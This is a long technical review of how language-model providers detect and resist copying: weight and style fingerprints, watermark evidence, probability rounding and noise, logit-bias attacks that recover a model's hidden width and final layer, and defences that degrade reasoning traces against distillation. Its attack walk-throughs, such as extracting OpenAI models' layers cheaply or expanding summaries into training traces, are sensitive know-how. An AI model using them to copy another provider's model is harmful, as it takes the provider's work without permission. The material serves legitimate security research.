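An owner who never prepared a fingerprint can still check whether another model resembles theirs, but Xu and colleagues found that comparing weights isn't a reliable way to do it. They measured how far the weights of various models were from those of Llama 2 7B. Three unrelated models were at distances of 115 to 145, while models derived from Llama 2 7B ranged from 0.7 to 189, because heavy retraining can move a derived model farther from the original than an unrelated model is. A very small distance is therefore good evidence of descent, but a large distance doesn't rule it out.

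When a model's weights are private, its outputs still provide evidence. Researchers can train a classifier to recognise models by their style without altering the models or reducing their quality. According to Nasery and colleagues, the usual classifiers assign each suspect to one of a fixed list of known models. Even a new, independent model will therefore be matched to one on the list.

A classifier also has to separate a model's habits from the demands of the task. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) uses 19 models, including several each from the Llama and Qwen families, and a control set with tasks as different as explaining a concept and writing a story. Testing models from the same family matters because they may share many habits, while an accusation usually names one particular ancestor.

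Shared habits can also have innocent causes. Zhao and colleagues note that some models suspected of copying give answers strikingly similar to a commercial model's and even identify themselves as that model. Distillation could explain this, but so could training on web text that includes chatbot answers other people have posted. A natural fingerprint has no secret key, so the owner can't calculate how often an unrelated model would match by chance and has to estimate the rate from whichever models are available for comparison. Natural fingerprints are therefore more useful for deciding whom to investigate than for proving that a model was copied.

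### Whether proof after the fact deters copying

Dai and Dong (2026) observe in *Let Them Steal* that watermarks preserve the service for ordinary users but are useful only after extraction has succeeded. The case for these marks therefore rests largely on deterrence. If copying saves a firm $10 million and the firm expects a 20% chance of losing in court, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million for copying to lose money on average.

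The owner also needs someone to sue. The terms that Pan and colleagues collected from OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use the service to develop competing models, and the Llama 2 licence forbids using the model's output to improve most other language models. A claim for breach of contract is simplest against a customer who accepted those terms, and harder against a developer who downloaded answers that someone else had collected and who may never have agreed to the terms. Sander and colleagues note that it is an open question whether a student model counts as a derivative work of its teacher. Their test can show that a model learned from marked text, but not who obtained the text or how.

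Nasery and colleagues cite two cases from 2024 which show that the effect of tracing a model's origin depends heavily on who released it. The developers of Llama3-V did not credit the Chinese model from which they derived it, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Outsiders compared the two models' behaviour, and the resulting publicity led the developers to withdraw Llama3-V. No court was involved, but the developers were publicly known and had reputations to protect. The second model, miqu-1-70b, was published by an anonymous user and turned out to be a proprietary model that its developer had shared privately with early customers. Tracing it to that developer did not identify the person who leaked it and could not remove the copies that people had already downloaded.

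These tests can also lead to false accusations, even when the p-value is small. The uncorrected test in Sander and colleagues' experiments would have flagged innocent models with near certainty. Chance errors also add up when many models are screened, so an owner who tests thousands of them needs a far stricter threshold than 1%.

Even when a test correctly finds that a model was trained on watermarked text, its developer may not have deliberately copied the watermarked model. Sander and colleagues mention that crowd workers sometimes use ChatGPT for tasks they are paid to do themselves, so a developer can buy supposedly human-written data and unknowingly train on a rival's answers. Someone who has stolen a watermark could also post large amounts of forged text for others to collect as training data. A start-up wrongly accused on such evidence might lose customers or investors long before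 it could clear its name, while a large provider that made the accusation would lose comparatively little.

The accused also needs a way to check the evidence. But revealing a watermark key makes forgery easy, and revealing a trigger lets every host block it. An independent examiner could instead test the suspect model and a set of unrelated models in confidence, using triggers the owner had deposited before release. The owner would be wise to deposit many triggers and use only a few in each dispute, because a host can record every question it receives.

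## Withholding and perturbing token probabilities

Watermarks and fingerprints help an owner only after someone has copied the model, whereas output perturbation is meant to make copying harder. Some APIs return token probabilities with the text, and providers can hide or distort them without changing the text.

### What a probability reveals

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied online services that train simple classifiers for customers. Amazon's service used logistic regression. For a yes-or-no question, this method multiplies each of the d input numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant β, and converts the total into a confidence:

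p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Anyone who sees p can reverse the formula, because ln(p/(1−p)) equals w·x + β. Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and d + 1 queries are enough to find the d weights and β. For example, if a classifier with two inputs returns a confidence of 0.731 for (0, 0), β is 1. If it returns 0.953 for (1, 0), w·x + β is 3, so the first weight is 2. If it returns 0.5 for (0, 1), w·x + β is 0, so the second weight is −1. These three queries are enough to copy the classifier exactly, whereas three yes-or-no answers would have revealed little more than the sign of w·x + β for each input.

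Tramèr and colleagues copied a handwritten-digit classifier on Amazon's service with 650 queries. The attack took 70 seconds and cost 7 cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts.

A language model has far too many layers for this kind of algebra, but its probabilities still help someone train a student model to copy it. Suppose the model gives three possible next words probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The text contains only one of those words. A copier estimating the 0.24 by repeating the request would need about 1,800 samples for a standard error of 0.01, while an API that returns probabilities supplies the number in one request. Researchers call the probabilities soft labels and the answer alone a hard label. Soft labels also show which wrong answers are nearly right by the teacher's estimate.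 For a photograph of a wolf, for example, the teacher would give "dog" a higher probability than "lorry".

### Fewer answers and fewer digits

The simplest defence is to return only the top answer, or the top few. Tramèr and colleagues could still copy classifiers that returned only a label, by searching for inputs close to where the label changes, but this took up to 100 times as many queries as when the classifiers also returned probabilities. For small neural networks, copies that agreed with the originals at least 98% of the time took an average of 108,200 queries, and it was unclear whether making them would cost less than paying for the service.

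Hiding an image classifier's probabilities protects it much more on some tasks than on others. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) gave copiers 50,000 queries. With labels alone, the strongest attack lost only 0.2% accuracy on a task with ten categories, but 23.4% on a task with 200 bird species. The probabilities probably matter more when many categories resemble one another. Hiding them might hinder someone copying a language model even more, because the model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. However, a single answer can contain hundreds of tokens, and each gives the copier another hard label, meaning the model's choice without its probabilities.

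Legitimate customers lose information too. A bank that sends doubtful transactions to its staff needs to know how confident the classifier is, which a "not fraud" label alone doesn't show. Rounding is a compromise, since the bank may need only one or two decimal places. When Tramèr and colleagues rounded confidences to four or five places, their equation-solving attack worked as well as before. BigML, another of the services they studied, already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked much better than copying the model from labels alone. Rounding protected decision trees better, because the attacker used distinctive confidence values to tell the branches apart. Rounding to three or four places severely weakened the attack on most of the trees they tested.

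In a language model, rounding to two decimal places turns the probabilities of almost the whole vocabulary into 0.00. An attacker can get around this if the API also offers logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens. For example, a token with a probability of 0.0001 rounds to 0.00, but adding 8 to its logit multiplies its odds by 2,981 and raises the reported probability to 0.23. The attacker can then convert 0.23 to odds and divide by 2,981 to recover the original 0.0001 to within about 3%.

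### Noise and repeated questions

A provider can instead add random noise to the numbers. APIs usually return the logarithm of each probability, so suppose that a token's true log-probability is −2 and the provider adds noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. One answer might be −1.4 and the next −2.3. If the provider draws fresh noise each time, the average of n answers has a standard deviation of

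0.5 / √n

Averaging the answers to 100 identical queries reduces the noise to 0.05, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.005. A customer who asks once gets the full error, and an error of one standard deviation makes the probability look 1.6 times too high or too low. The noise therefore harms an honest customer more than a patient copier. Someone training a student model may not need to repeat questions, because training fits one model to many similar examples and independent errors partly cancel.

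The provider can prevent this averaging by always giving the same query the same noise, a method that Pang and colleagues proposed for watermark detectors. A copier would then have to vary the query slightly, perhaps by adding a polite phrase, to get new noise without changing the true answer much. The average would describe a group of similar queries instead of one, which may be good enough for training. The provider could give similar queries the same noise, but it would have to decide in advance what counts as similar.

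Some defences replace the noise with a fixed formula. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) describes one called reverse sigmoid, which maps several true probabilities to the same distorted value, so nobody can undo it exactly. An approximate reversal may be enough, though. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) point out in *ADS-C* that attackers can train a network to invert distortions that depend only on the input. For instance, an attacker could apply the published formula to their own models, where they can see both the true and the distorted probabilities, and train the network on those pairs.

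### Bending probabilities to mislead a student

Orekondy and colleagues designed their distortion to do as much damage as possible to a student. During training, each answer pushes the student's weights in some direction, given by the gradient. Their method, prediction poisoning, looks for probabilities that push the weights as far as possible from the right direction, within a set limit on how much the answer may change. It works in three steps:

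1. The provider cannot see the copier's student, so it computes gradients on a stand-in model. A network with fixed random weights worked best.
2. For each category, it works out how badly a student would be misled by an answer that gave that category a probability of 1, and picks the worst.
3. It mixes that extreme answer into the true one, as far as the limit allows.

Suppose the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third category would mislead the student most. If the provider mixes in 20% of an extreme answer that puts all the probability on the third category, the result is 0.56, 0.16 and 0.28. The top answer is still correct, but the second and third swap ranks. At 50%, the mixture gives 0.35, 0.10 and 0.55, so the provider's own customers would also get the wrong top answer.

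Against four copying attacks, the method reduced the accuracy of the copies by 30% to 53% on handwritten digits and by 13% to 28% on birds. The accuracy of the provider's own model fell by 1% to 2%. That is a good trade-off for customers who want only the top answer, but those who rely on the confidence or the runner-up get deliberately misleading numbers. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) tests a copying attack that uses only labels. In its tests, the stronger of two poisoning settings reduced the defended classifier's accuracy from 91.56% to 89.45%.

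A copier who knows about the poisoning can ignore the probabilities and train on the top labels. Ullah and Khojasteh show this with a recent defence for classifiers, which they adapted from a method for protecting language models' reasoning. The defence distorts the probabilities as far as possible without changing the top label, so the provider loses no accuracy. Students trained on the distorted probabilities lost between 13 and 30 percentage points on three image tasks. Students trained on the top labels alone lost nothing, and in the reported comparisons they ended up 17 to 30 points ahead of those trained on the probabilities.

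Ullah and Khojasteh also propose, as a useful minimum standard, that a defence should reduce the copy's accuracy by more than the original's, since otherwise the provider might as well sell a worse model. The method they started from failed this test when they applied it unmodified to classifiers. At one setting, it reduced the copy's accuracy by 5.9 points and the original's by 12.2.

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, consider a copier who first tries to reconstruct the true probabilities from the distorted ones. They argue that earlier distortions cannot effectively stop the latest attacks of this kind. Their defence limits how much information the returned probabilities contain about the true ones, while keeping the damage to honest users within a set limit. Rounding is a crude example of this principle. If 0.231 and 0.234 both become 0.23, no method can tell from that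 answer alone which was the original. Tang and colleagues report significantly better protection against adaptive attacks than earlier methods gave, with less loss of usefulness.

Sun and colleagues suggest applying the same idea to language models by clipping, randomly rounding or adding calibrated noise to the top few log-probabilities, without changing the text. This would make the probabilities worse training material, but a student model would still learn from the unchanged text. Providers have to keep that text useful because it is the product they sell.

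### Why language-model logits leak the final layer

Token probabilities also reveal something about the model's internal structure. Just before it produces logits, a language model condenses everything it has computed about the prompt into a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h. The final layer is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary and d columns, and the logits are

ℓ = W h

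Here d is the model's hidden width, usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens. All 100,000 logits therefore depend on only a few thousand numbers.

A toy model with four tokens and a hidden width of two shows the consequence. The rows of W are (1, 0) for "cold", (0, 1) for "warm", (1, 1) for "wet" and (2, 1) for "dry".

| Prompt | Hidden vector | "cold" | "warm" | "wet" | "dry" |
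|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Second | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Third | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

An attacker sees the logits but not the hidden vectors. The third row of logits is the sum of the first two, and the logits for any other prompt would also be a combination of those two rows. Although each row has four numbers, all the rows lie on a plane, so the attacker can conclude that the hidden width is two. The attacker can also work out missing logits. If a new prompt gives "cold" a logit of 2 and "warm" a logit of 5, the logits for "wet" and "dry" must be 7 and 9.

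Probabilities reveal only the differences between logits, but those differences depend on the same two hidden numbers, so the argument still works.

With a real model, the attacker collects logits for more and more prompts until new rows stop adding new directions. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so no row is an exact combination of the others. The attacker therefore calculates singular values, which measure how far the collected rows extend in each direction, and looks for a sudden drop. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models, and the measured width was exact or off by one for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but measured 757 because it uses only 757 of its dimensions.

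The same calculation also recovers the final layer, W, up to an unknown mixing of its columns. The attacker obtains W·G, where G is an unknown d × d matrix. For a width of 1,024, G has about a million entries. Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody can recover W exactly from the logits of a standard transformer.

### What two groups recovered

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned every logit. OpenAI's returned the five highest log-probabilities and let customers add up to 100 to the logits of as many as 300 tokens, which was enough to reconstruct the rest. An attacker can add a large bias to four unlikely tokens so that they appear in the top five beside the model's most likely token, then subtract the bias to find how far their logits originally were from that token's. Each request reveals four logits, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests per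 prompt. Measuring the model's number of hidden dimensions takes fewer requests, because the attacker needs logits for only slightly more tokens than there are dimensions.

The costs of the attack on OpenAI's models show how cheap these requests were:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
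| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers did not carry out the attacks marked as estimates.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same leak. The API gave slightly different probabilities when they repeated a query, perhaps because OpenAI ran copies of the model on different hardware. They used the gap between the two most likely tokens, which differs from copy to copy, to work out which copy had produced each response, because averaging the responses would have mixed the copies together. In their cost estimate, which assumes four copies, identifying the copy raises the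 number of requests per prompt from 25,000 to 133,000.

Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the model's width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs can only make a model look wider. This guess is less certain than the measurement, since Carlini and colleagues found that babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which is not a power of two, and a width of 4,608 would fit the measured range without any faulty outputs. Finlayson and colleagues also inferred that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, but this depends on their guess about its width and on the model having ordinary proportions.

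Neither group recovered any other layer, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer. The stolen layer wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model, but its width gives a rough idea of the model's size, which many companies keep secret. Once an attacker knows the space that the full probabilities lie in, collecting them also takes far fewer requests. Finlayson and colleagues estimate about 800 for each new prompt, instead of 25,000 or more, and one attacker could do the preparatory work and share the result.

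### What it costs to close the leak

Providers have several ways to block the attack, and most of them take something away from customers.

| Change | Effect on the attack | Cost to customers or the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Stops the known versions | Customers lose a way to control the wording or format of answers |
| Forbid logit bias and probabilities in the same request | Makes it about ten times as expensive | Customers can't see how a bias changes the probabilities |
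| Limit biased requests for each prompt | Hides widths above a chosen size | The provider has to track prompts across all its customers |
| Add noise | Stops it if there is enough noise | Probabilities become less accurate |
| Add random numbers to the hidden vector | Makes the model look wider than it is | Little effect on answers |

An API that restricts its output can still expose the probabilities it withholds. Suppose it returns only the probability of the most likely token, and customers can only lower a chosen token's logit by 1. In the three-token example with logits 2, 1 and 0, lowering the second token's logit raises the first token's probability from 0.67 to 0.79, and customers can calculate the second token's probability from the size of that rise. Carlini and colleagues found that this works in practice, though with much less precision.

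They suggest replacing logit bias with a list of tokens the model must not use, which would keep some of the feature's usefulness. By the same arithmetic, such a list could still leak information if the API recalculated the probabilities after blocking a token. Blocking the second token would raise the first token's probability to 0.88, from which an attacker could again work out the second token's original probability. To prevent this, the provider would have to return probabilities from before the blocking, or none at all.

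Even an API that returns no probabilities can leak them if it lets users set a logit bias. The attacker raises a token's bias until the model just starts to output it, and the bias required shows how far its logit was below that of the top token. The best version of this attack needed 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API returned the top five log-probabilities. At those rates, extracting the final layer of ada would still cost well under $100, although extracting a larger model's could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

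Request limits work only if the provider can tell which accounts are run by the same party. Ullah and Khojasteh cite Anthropic's disclosure of a copying campaign in which about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should consider leaving the leak open, because closing it would also stop honest users from checking which model they are being served. The space in which a model's logits lie is practically unique to that model, so outsiders can use it as a fingerprint. If the probabilities change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has retrained or replaced the final layer. Customers could use this to detect an unannounced update, and a developer could catch a company selling its open model in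 breach of the licence. The company could avoid detection by fine-tuning the model slightly, so a mismatch does not rule out a breach.

### What providers expose now

OpenAI had already removed one useful combination of settings in 2023, when it stopped customers from getting log-probabilities for the tokens of their own prompts. OpenAI and Google responded to Carlini and colleagues' attack with changes that either blocked it or made it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the expense to deter attackers, since the slower attack that uses no probabilities was still possible in theory.

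According to Sun and colleagues, most language-model APIs returned only text by August 2026. This protects a model's final layer and exact probabilities much better than the APIs of early 2024 did, but it does little to prevent distillation, because an attacker can train on the text alone. Sun and colleagues copied grading models this way, without access to logits.

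## Degrading reasoning traces so that they teach less

Distilling a model requires only the text it produces, and the most valuable text is often the reasoning trace, which the model writes while working towards its answer. To make the trace less useful for training a copy, a provider can steer the model towards different wording, edit the trace afterwards, or show customers only a summary. Customers read the same text, so these changes may also make the model's reasoning harder for them to follow.

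### Why a worked solution teaches more than an answer

In a typical school problem, George has visited 6 countries, Joseph half as many as George, Patrick three times as many as Joseph, and Zack twice as many as Patrick. Zack has visited 18, but a student model trained only on that answer could learn to multiply 6 by 3. A trace that goes from 6 to 3 to 9 to 18 shows each operation in order and provides many more tokens to learn from.

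Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, compared training on final answers with training on reasoning, using Meta's Llama 3.2 3B as the student. Before training, the student solved 0.8% of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Training on questions and final answers raised this to 3.4%, while training on reasoning from commercial models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI raised it to between 52% and 55%. On MATH, a collection of harder competition problems, the student reached 11% with final answers alone and 12% to 16% with reasoning.

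Some of the jump in GSM8K scores probably came from the model learning how to present an answer. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) measured the same untrained Llama at 0.8% and 21.1% in two different set-ups, so the lower score apparently understates how much arithmetic it could already do.

### Antidistillation sampling

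*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way for the teacher to choose tokens that harm a student trained on them while still reaching the right answer. Like prediction poisoning, the method uses a stand-in for the copier's unknown student, here a small language model. For each possible next token, the provider estimates whether training on it would make the stand-in better or worse at a chosen task, such as solving mathematics problems.

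Doing this directly would mean training the stand-in on every token in the vocabulary and testing it each time. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut:

1. Before serving any customers, the provider computes the gradient of the stand-in's errors on the task, the direction of change that makes the stand-in worse fastest.
2. It makes a second copy of the stand-in and moves its weights a tiny distance ε in that direction.
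3. While the teacher is writing, the provider runs both copies and calculates a harm score for each possible next token x:

Δ(x) = (log p_worse(x) − log p_stand-in(x)) / ε

4. The teacher draws its next token from the adjusted probabilities:

p(x) ∝ exp(log p_teacher(x)/τ + λΔ(x))

Here τ is the temperature, λ sets the strength of the defence, and ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to 1. A token has a positive Δ if the worsened copy assigns it a higher probability than the original stand-in does. Training on such a token moves a student's weights partly in the harmful direction. The shortcut works because the effect depends on how closely the token's training update agrees with the harmful direction. The provider can measure that agreement either by how the update changes the student's performance or by how a step in the harmful direction changes the token's probability.

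Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "then" 0.4, with τ at 1. If λΔ is 0 for "so" and 1 for "then", the probability of "then" rises to 0.64. As with the green-list watermark, the effect is much smaller where the teacher gives one token nearly all the probability.

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the stand-in and Llama 3.2 3B as the copier's student. The teacher could still answer 70% of questions correctly while writing traces that left the student worse than before training. Raising the temperature, which degrades traces at random, had the same effect on the student only once the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. The defence worked even though the stand-in and the student came from different model families.

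Customers still lost a lot of accuracy. The 70% probably refers to GSM8K, where Allouah and colleagues measured the same teacher at 87% without a defence. If so, customers would have lost about a fifth of their correct answers.

### Damage that readers can see

Accuracy tests check only the final answer, so they miss damage to the reasoning trace. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, found that antidistillation sampling could make the teacher switch to another language midway through answering an English question. Other traces contained meaningless fragments or reached the right answer through incoherent reasoning.

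In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) report that the average trace under this defence contained roughly 600 repeated tokens, and that about 59% of it had no meaningful content. Some of their settings were much stronger than a provider would use, and cut the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K from 89% to between 11% and 39%. The mildest setting on MATH lowered the teacher's accuracy by only about one percentage point, and a language model's rating of its writing fell only from 4.62 to 4.44.

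The defence is also slow because the provider has to run the stand-in for every token. In Dao and colleagues' tests, a batch of answers took 89 seconds instead of 26, and peak memory use nearly doubled.

Hartman and colleagues argue that such obvious flaws let a copier find and discard the bad traces. But simple filters helped copiers little in two other sets of tests. Allouah and colleagues removed traces that contained an unexpected script or repeated a token more than eight times in a row, and the student gained only 2.6 percentage points. Dao and colleagues discarded the 20% of traces to which a language model assigned the lowest probability. This changed the student's accuracy by between −1.4 and +2.7 points, depending on the strength of the defence.

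A copier who discards a bad trace still lacks a good one, but may get one by asking the teacher again. Hartman and colleagues report clear gains for a copier who asked each question several times and filtered out repetitive answers.

### The Distillation Game

A copier can also keep every trace but learn more from some than from others. Allouah and colleagues treat this as a game. The teacher wants its output to stay close to normal but teach as little as possible, and the student decides how much weight to give each example. Let v be the teaching value of a trace, meaning how much training on it would help the student. They prove that, for a given v, the best strategies are:

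- Teacher: released probability ∝ original probability × e^(−λv)
- Student: training weight ∝ released probability × e^(ηv)

The teacher's λ is larger when the provider tolerates bigger changes to the output, and the student's η is larger when the copier is more selective.

Suppose the teacher is equally likely to write either of two traces, one with a teaching value of 1 and the other with a value of 0. With λ at 1, the teacher multiplies the useful trace's probability by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. After rescaling, the useful trace appears 27% of the time and the useless one 73%. A student with η at 1 multiplies the weight of the useful trace by e, or about 2.72, which restores the 50/50 balance. With η at 2, the student would overshoot and give the useful trace 73% of the weight.

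Reweighting can't recover traces that the teacher never produced. With λ at 5, the useful trace would appear in only about 7 of every 1,000 answers, and a student model that restored the balance by reweighting would get half of its training signal from those seven. Customers would also rarely see the useful trace.

The student also has to estimate v. In the experiments, the copier keeps a separate set of problems with known solutions. For each small batch of traces, the copier calculates how much learning from each trace would reduce the student's errors on those problems, then weights the traces accordingly. A provider makes nearly the same calculation in antidistillation sampling, which Allouah and colleagues show approximates the teacher's best strategy.

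### A cheaper defence and a stricter test

Allouah and colleagues also derived a new defence from the teacher's rule. Instead of computing gradients, it estimates teaching value from how much more likely the teacher finds a piece of text than the stand-in does. The idea is that such text probably contains something the student has yet to learn. With this measure of v, the teacher's rule becomes

p(x) ∝ p_teacher(x)^(1−γ) × p_stand-in(x)^γ

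This is called product-of-experts sampling, because it multiplies the predictions of two models. The rule is defined for whole traces, but the software applies it one token at a time. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the stand-in gives each 0.5. With γ at 0.65, the value used on GSM8K, the first token's probability falls to 0.62.

The table compares students trained on equally weighted traces with students trained using the adaptive weights. The models were the same ones Savani and colleagues used.

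| Test and defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student, equal weights | Student, adaptive weights | Time to write answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.93× |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.64× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.85× |
| MATH, product of experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.33× |

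Adaptive weights raised the student's accuracy by about 50% in relative terms on both tests when the teacher used antidistillation sampling. They made almost no difference when the teacher had no defence, so the student was recovering accuracy the defence had removed, not just benefiting from a better training method.

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the adaptive student's score by about 5 points and the teacher's by roughly the same amount. It therefore only just meets the minimum standard that Ullah and Khojasteh proposed for classifiers, which is that a defence should harm the copy more than the original. Product-of-experts sampling did slightly better, lowering the student's score by 7 points and the teacher's by 6. The MATH results are weaker evidence about either defence, because the student reached only 15% even with clean traces and the scores varied considerably between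 runs.

Product-of-experts sampling also left explanations that were easier to check, according to ratings by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a person who rated 30 of the traces mostly agreed. The method was also easier to set up. When Allouah and colleagues switched to a smaller stand-in without adjusting the strength, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 78% with product-of-experts sampling but to 21% with antidistillation sampling.

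The attacker in these tests only reweighted traces the teacher had provided. An attacker who also asked new questions or rewrote the answers could presumably recover more, so Allouah and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what a defence leaks.

### Further training after copying

Tests of these defences usually measure the student as soon as distillation ends. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a serious copier would continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the software adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely.

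Reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one. A student that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If training on copied traces improves its odds to one in 100, that chance rises to 63%. The student would still almost always fail a test that allows one attempt, but it would have successes to learn from. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, distillation generally increased the share of problems a student could solve given many attempts, and further training made it more likely to succeed on the first attempt.

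The three tested strengths of antidistillation sampling reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to its normal level. The student was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the scores are averages over three mathematics tests.

| Teacher's relative loss | Student after distillation | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% |
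| 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% |

The gap closed at the two lower strengths but remained at the highest, where the teacher was also nearly useless to customers. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial provider.

However, the same student reached 40.3% through reinforcement learning without copying a teacher, so the gap closed largely because copying had added so little. The best evidence against the defence comes from Minerva, one of the two harder tests. Reinforcement learning alone gave 36.9% on Minerva, and first copying the undefended teacher raised this to 39.4%. First copying the teacher at the two lower defence strengths instead gave 39.3% and 39.2%, so the degraded traces were almost as useful as the clean ones.

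A second experiment, with Llama 3.2 3B as the student, gave a different result. After reinforcement learning, the student averaged 27.9% if it had first been trained on an undefended teacher's traces and 24.3% if it had not been trained on any traces. When a defence reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10% or 30%, the student reached only 22.3% or 21.4%, so it would have done better without the traces. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that this may simply be because the teacher was worse, but the traces harm the student whatever the reason. The provider still has to accept the 10% loss in accuracy, because weaker settings had no noticeable effect on the student after distillation.

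The paper title's claim that defences "easily break" therefore fits one of the two students much better than the other. Javaheri and colleagues lacked the resources to run reinforcement learning on models with more than 3 billion parameters, and they tested only mathematics. A company copying a leading model would train a far larger student and probably also want it to have skills such as programming.

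### Summaries in place of traces

The most widely deployed defence of this kind is to hide the full trace. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic return a summary of the model's reasoning with its final answer. Summaries also reduce the risk of revealing a password or other sensitive information from the trace. But Hartman and colleagues point out that they can introduce errors and leave out steps that a reader needs to check the answer.

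Javaheri and colleagues tested an attack in which a copier uses a small open model to expand each summary into a complete worked solution. The solution doesn't have to match the hidden trace as long as it is useful for training. They first tried this with an open teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so they could compare the expanded summaries with the real traces. The table shows the scores of Llama 3.2 3B after reinforcement learning.

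| What the student copied first | GSM8K | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Expanded summaries | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |

On the two harder tests, expanded summaries were about as useful for training the student as full traces. On GSM8K, the student trained on summaries scored lower than if it had copied nothing. A second round of distillation and reinforcement learning, on harder problems, corrected this and raised its GSM8K score to 49.0%. By then, the student trained on full traces led by about two points on each of the harder tests, so summaries may still limit what a persistent copier gains.

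Training on the summaries without expanding them brought no lasting benefit, and neither did training on solutions that the small model wrote without seeing a summary. The useful information therefore came from the summary, but the student could use it only after another model had filled in the steps.

The approach also worked on summaries from the commercial models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the expanded summaries did about as well as students trained on the full traces. In 2026, researchers showed that hidden traces could be recovered from commercial services, and at least one provider has since blocked the method.

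These were fairly short mathematics problems, and some of the summaries contained nearly all of the working. A summary of many pages of reasoning about a research problem would have to omit much more, and a small model might not be able to fill the gaps. The training also included a Llama student because Qwen2.5 students reached the same results after reinforcement learning whether they had first been trained on full traces, expanded summaries or neither.

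A provider can also rewrite traces instead of summarising them. Allouah and colleagues examined one such method, by Ma and colleagues, which had reportedly reduced a student's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7% to 8.6% while raising the teacher's from 88.8% to 91.6%. In the published training data, rewriting had shortened the median trace from 240 words to 2, and 72% of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer. The method therefore protected the reasoning mainly by removing it, which left the student little more than final answers to learn from. When Allouah and colleagues trained their own student on final answers, it reached only 3.4%.

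### Degrading traces less visibly

Newer defences try to avoid the garbled text that antidistillation sampling can produce. Dao and colleagues train an adapter, a small add-on that adjusts the teacher's logits. They use a stand-in student only during this training, not when customers use the model. A batch of answers therefore took 31.5 seconds, compared with 25.8 without the defence, and needed hardly any extra memory.

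When the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K was 79% to 80%, the adapter held the student to 47.7%, compared with 50.8% for antidistillation sampling. But the adapter lost more of its effect when the copier filtered out improbable traces. At the strongest setting, filtering raised the student's accuracy against the adapter from 34.2% to 44.6%, compared with 41.3% against antidistillation sampling with the same filter. With filtering, the adapter remained the stronger defence only at the two mildest settings.

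More fluent text did not clearly mean better reasoning. In a blind check of 100 traces, 36 of 50 from the adapter and 31 of 50 from antidistillation sampling were fully valid, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other 14 adapter traces, more than a quarter, had flaws that a careful reader could find.

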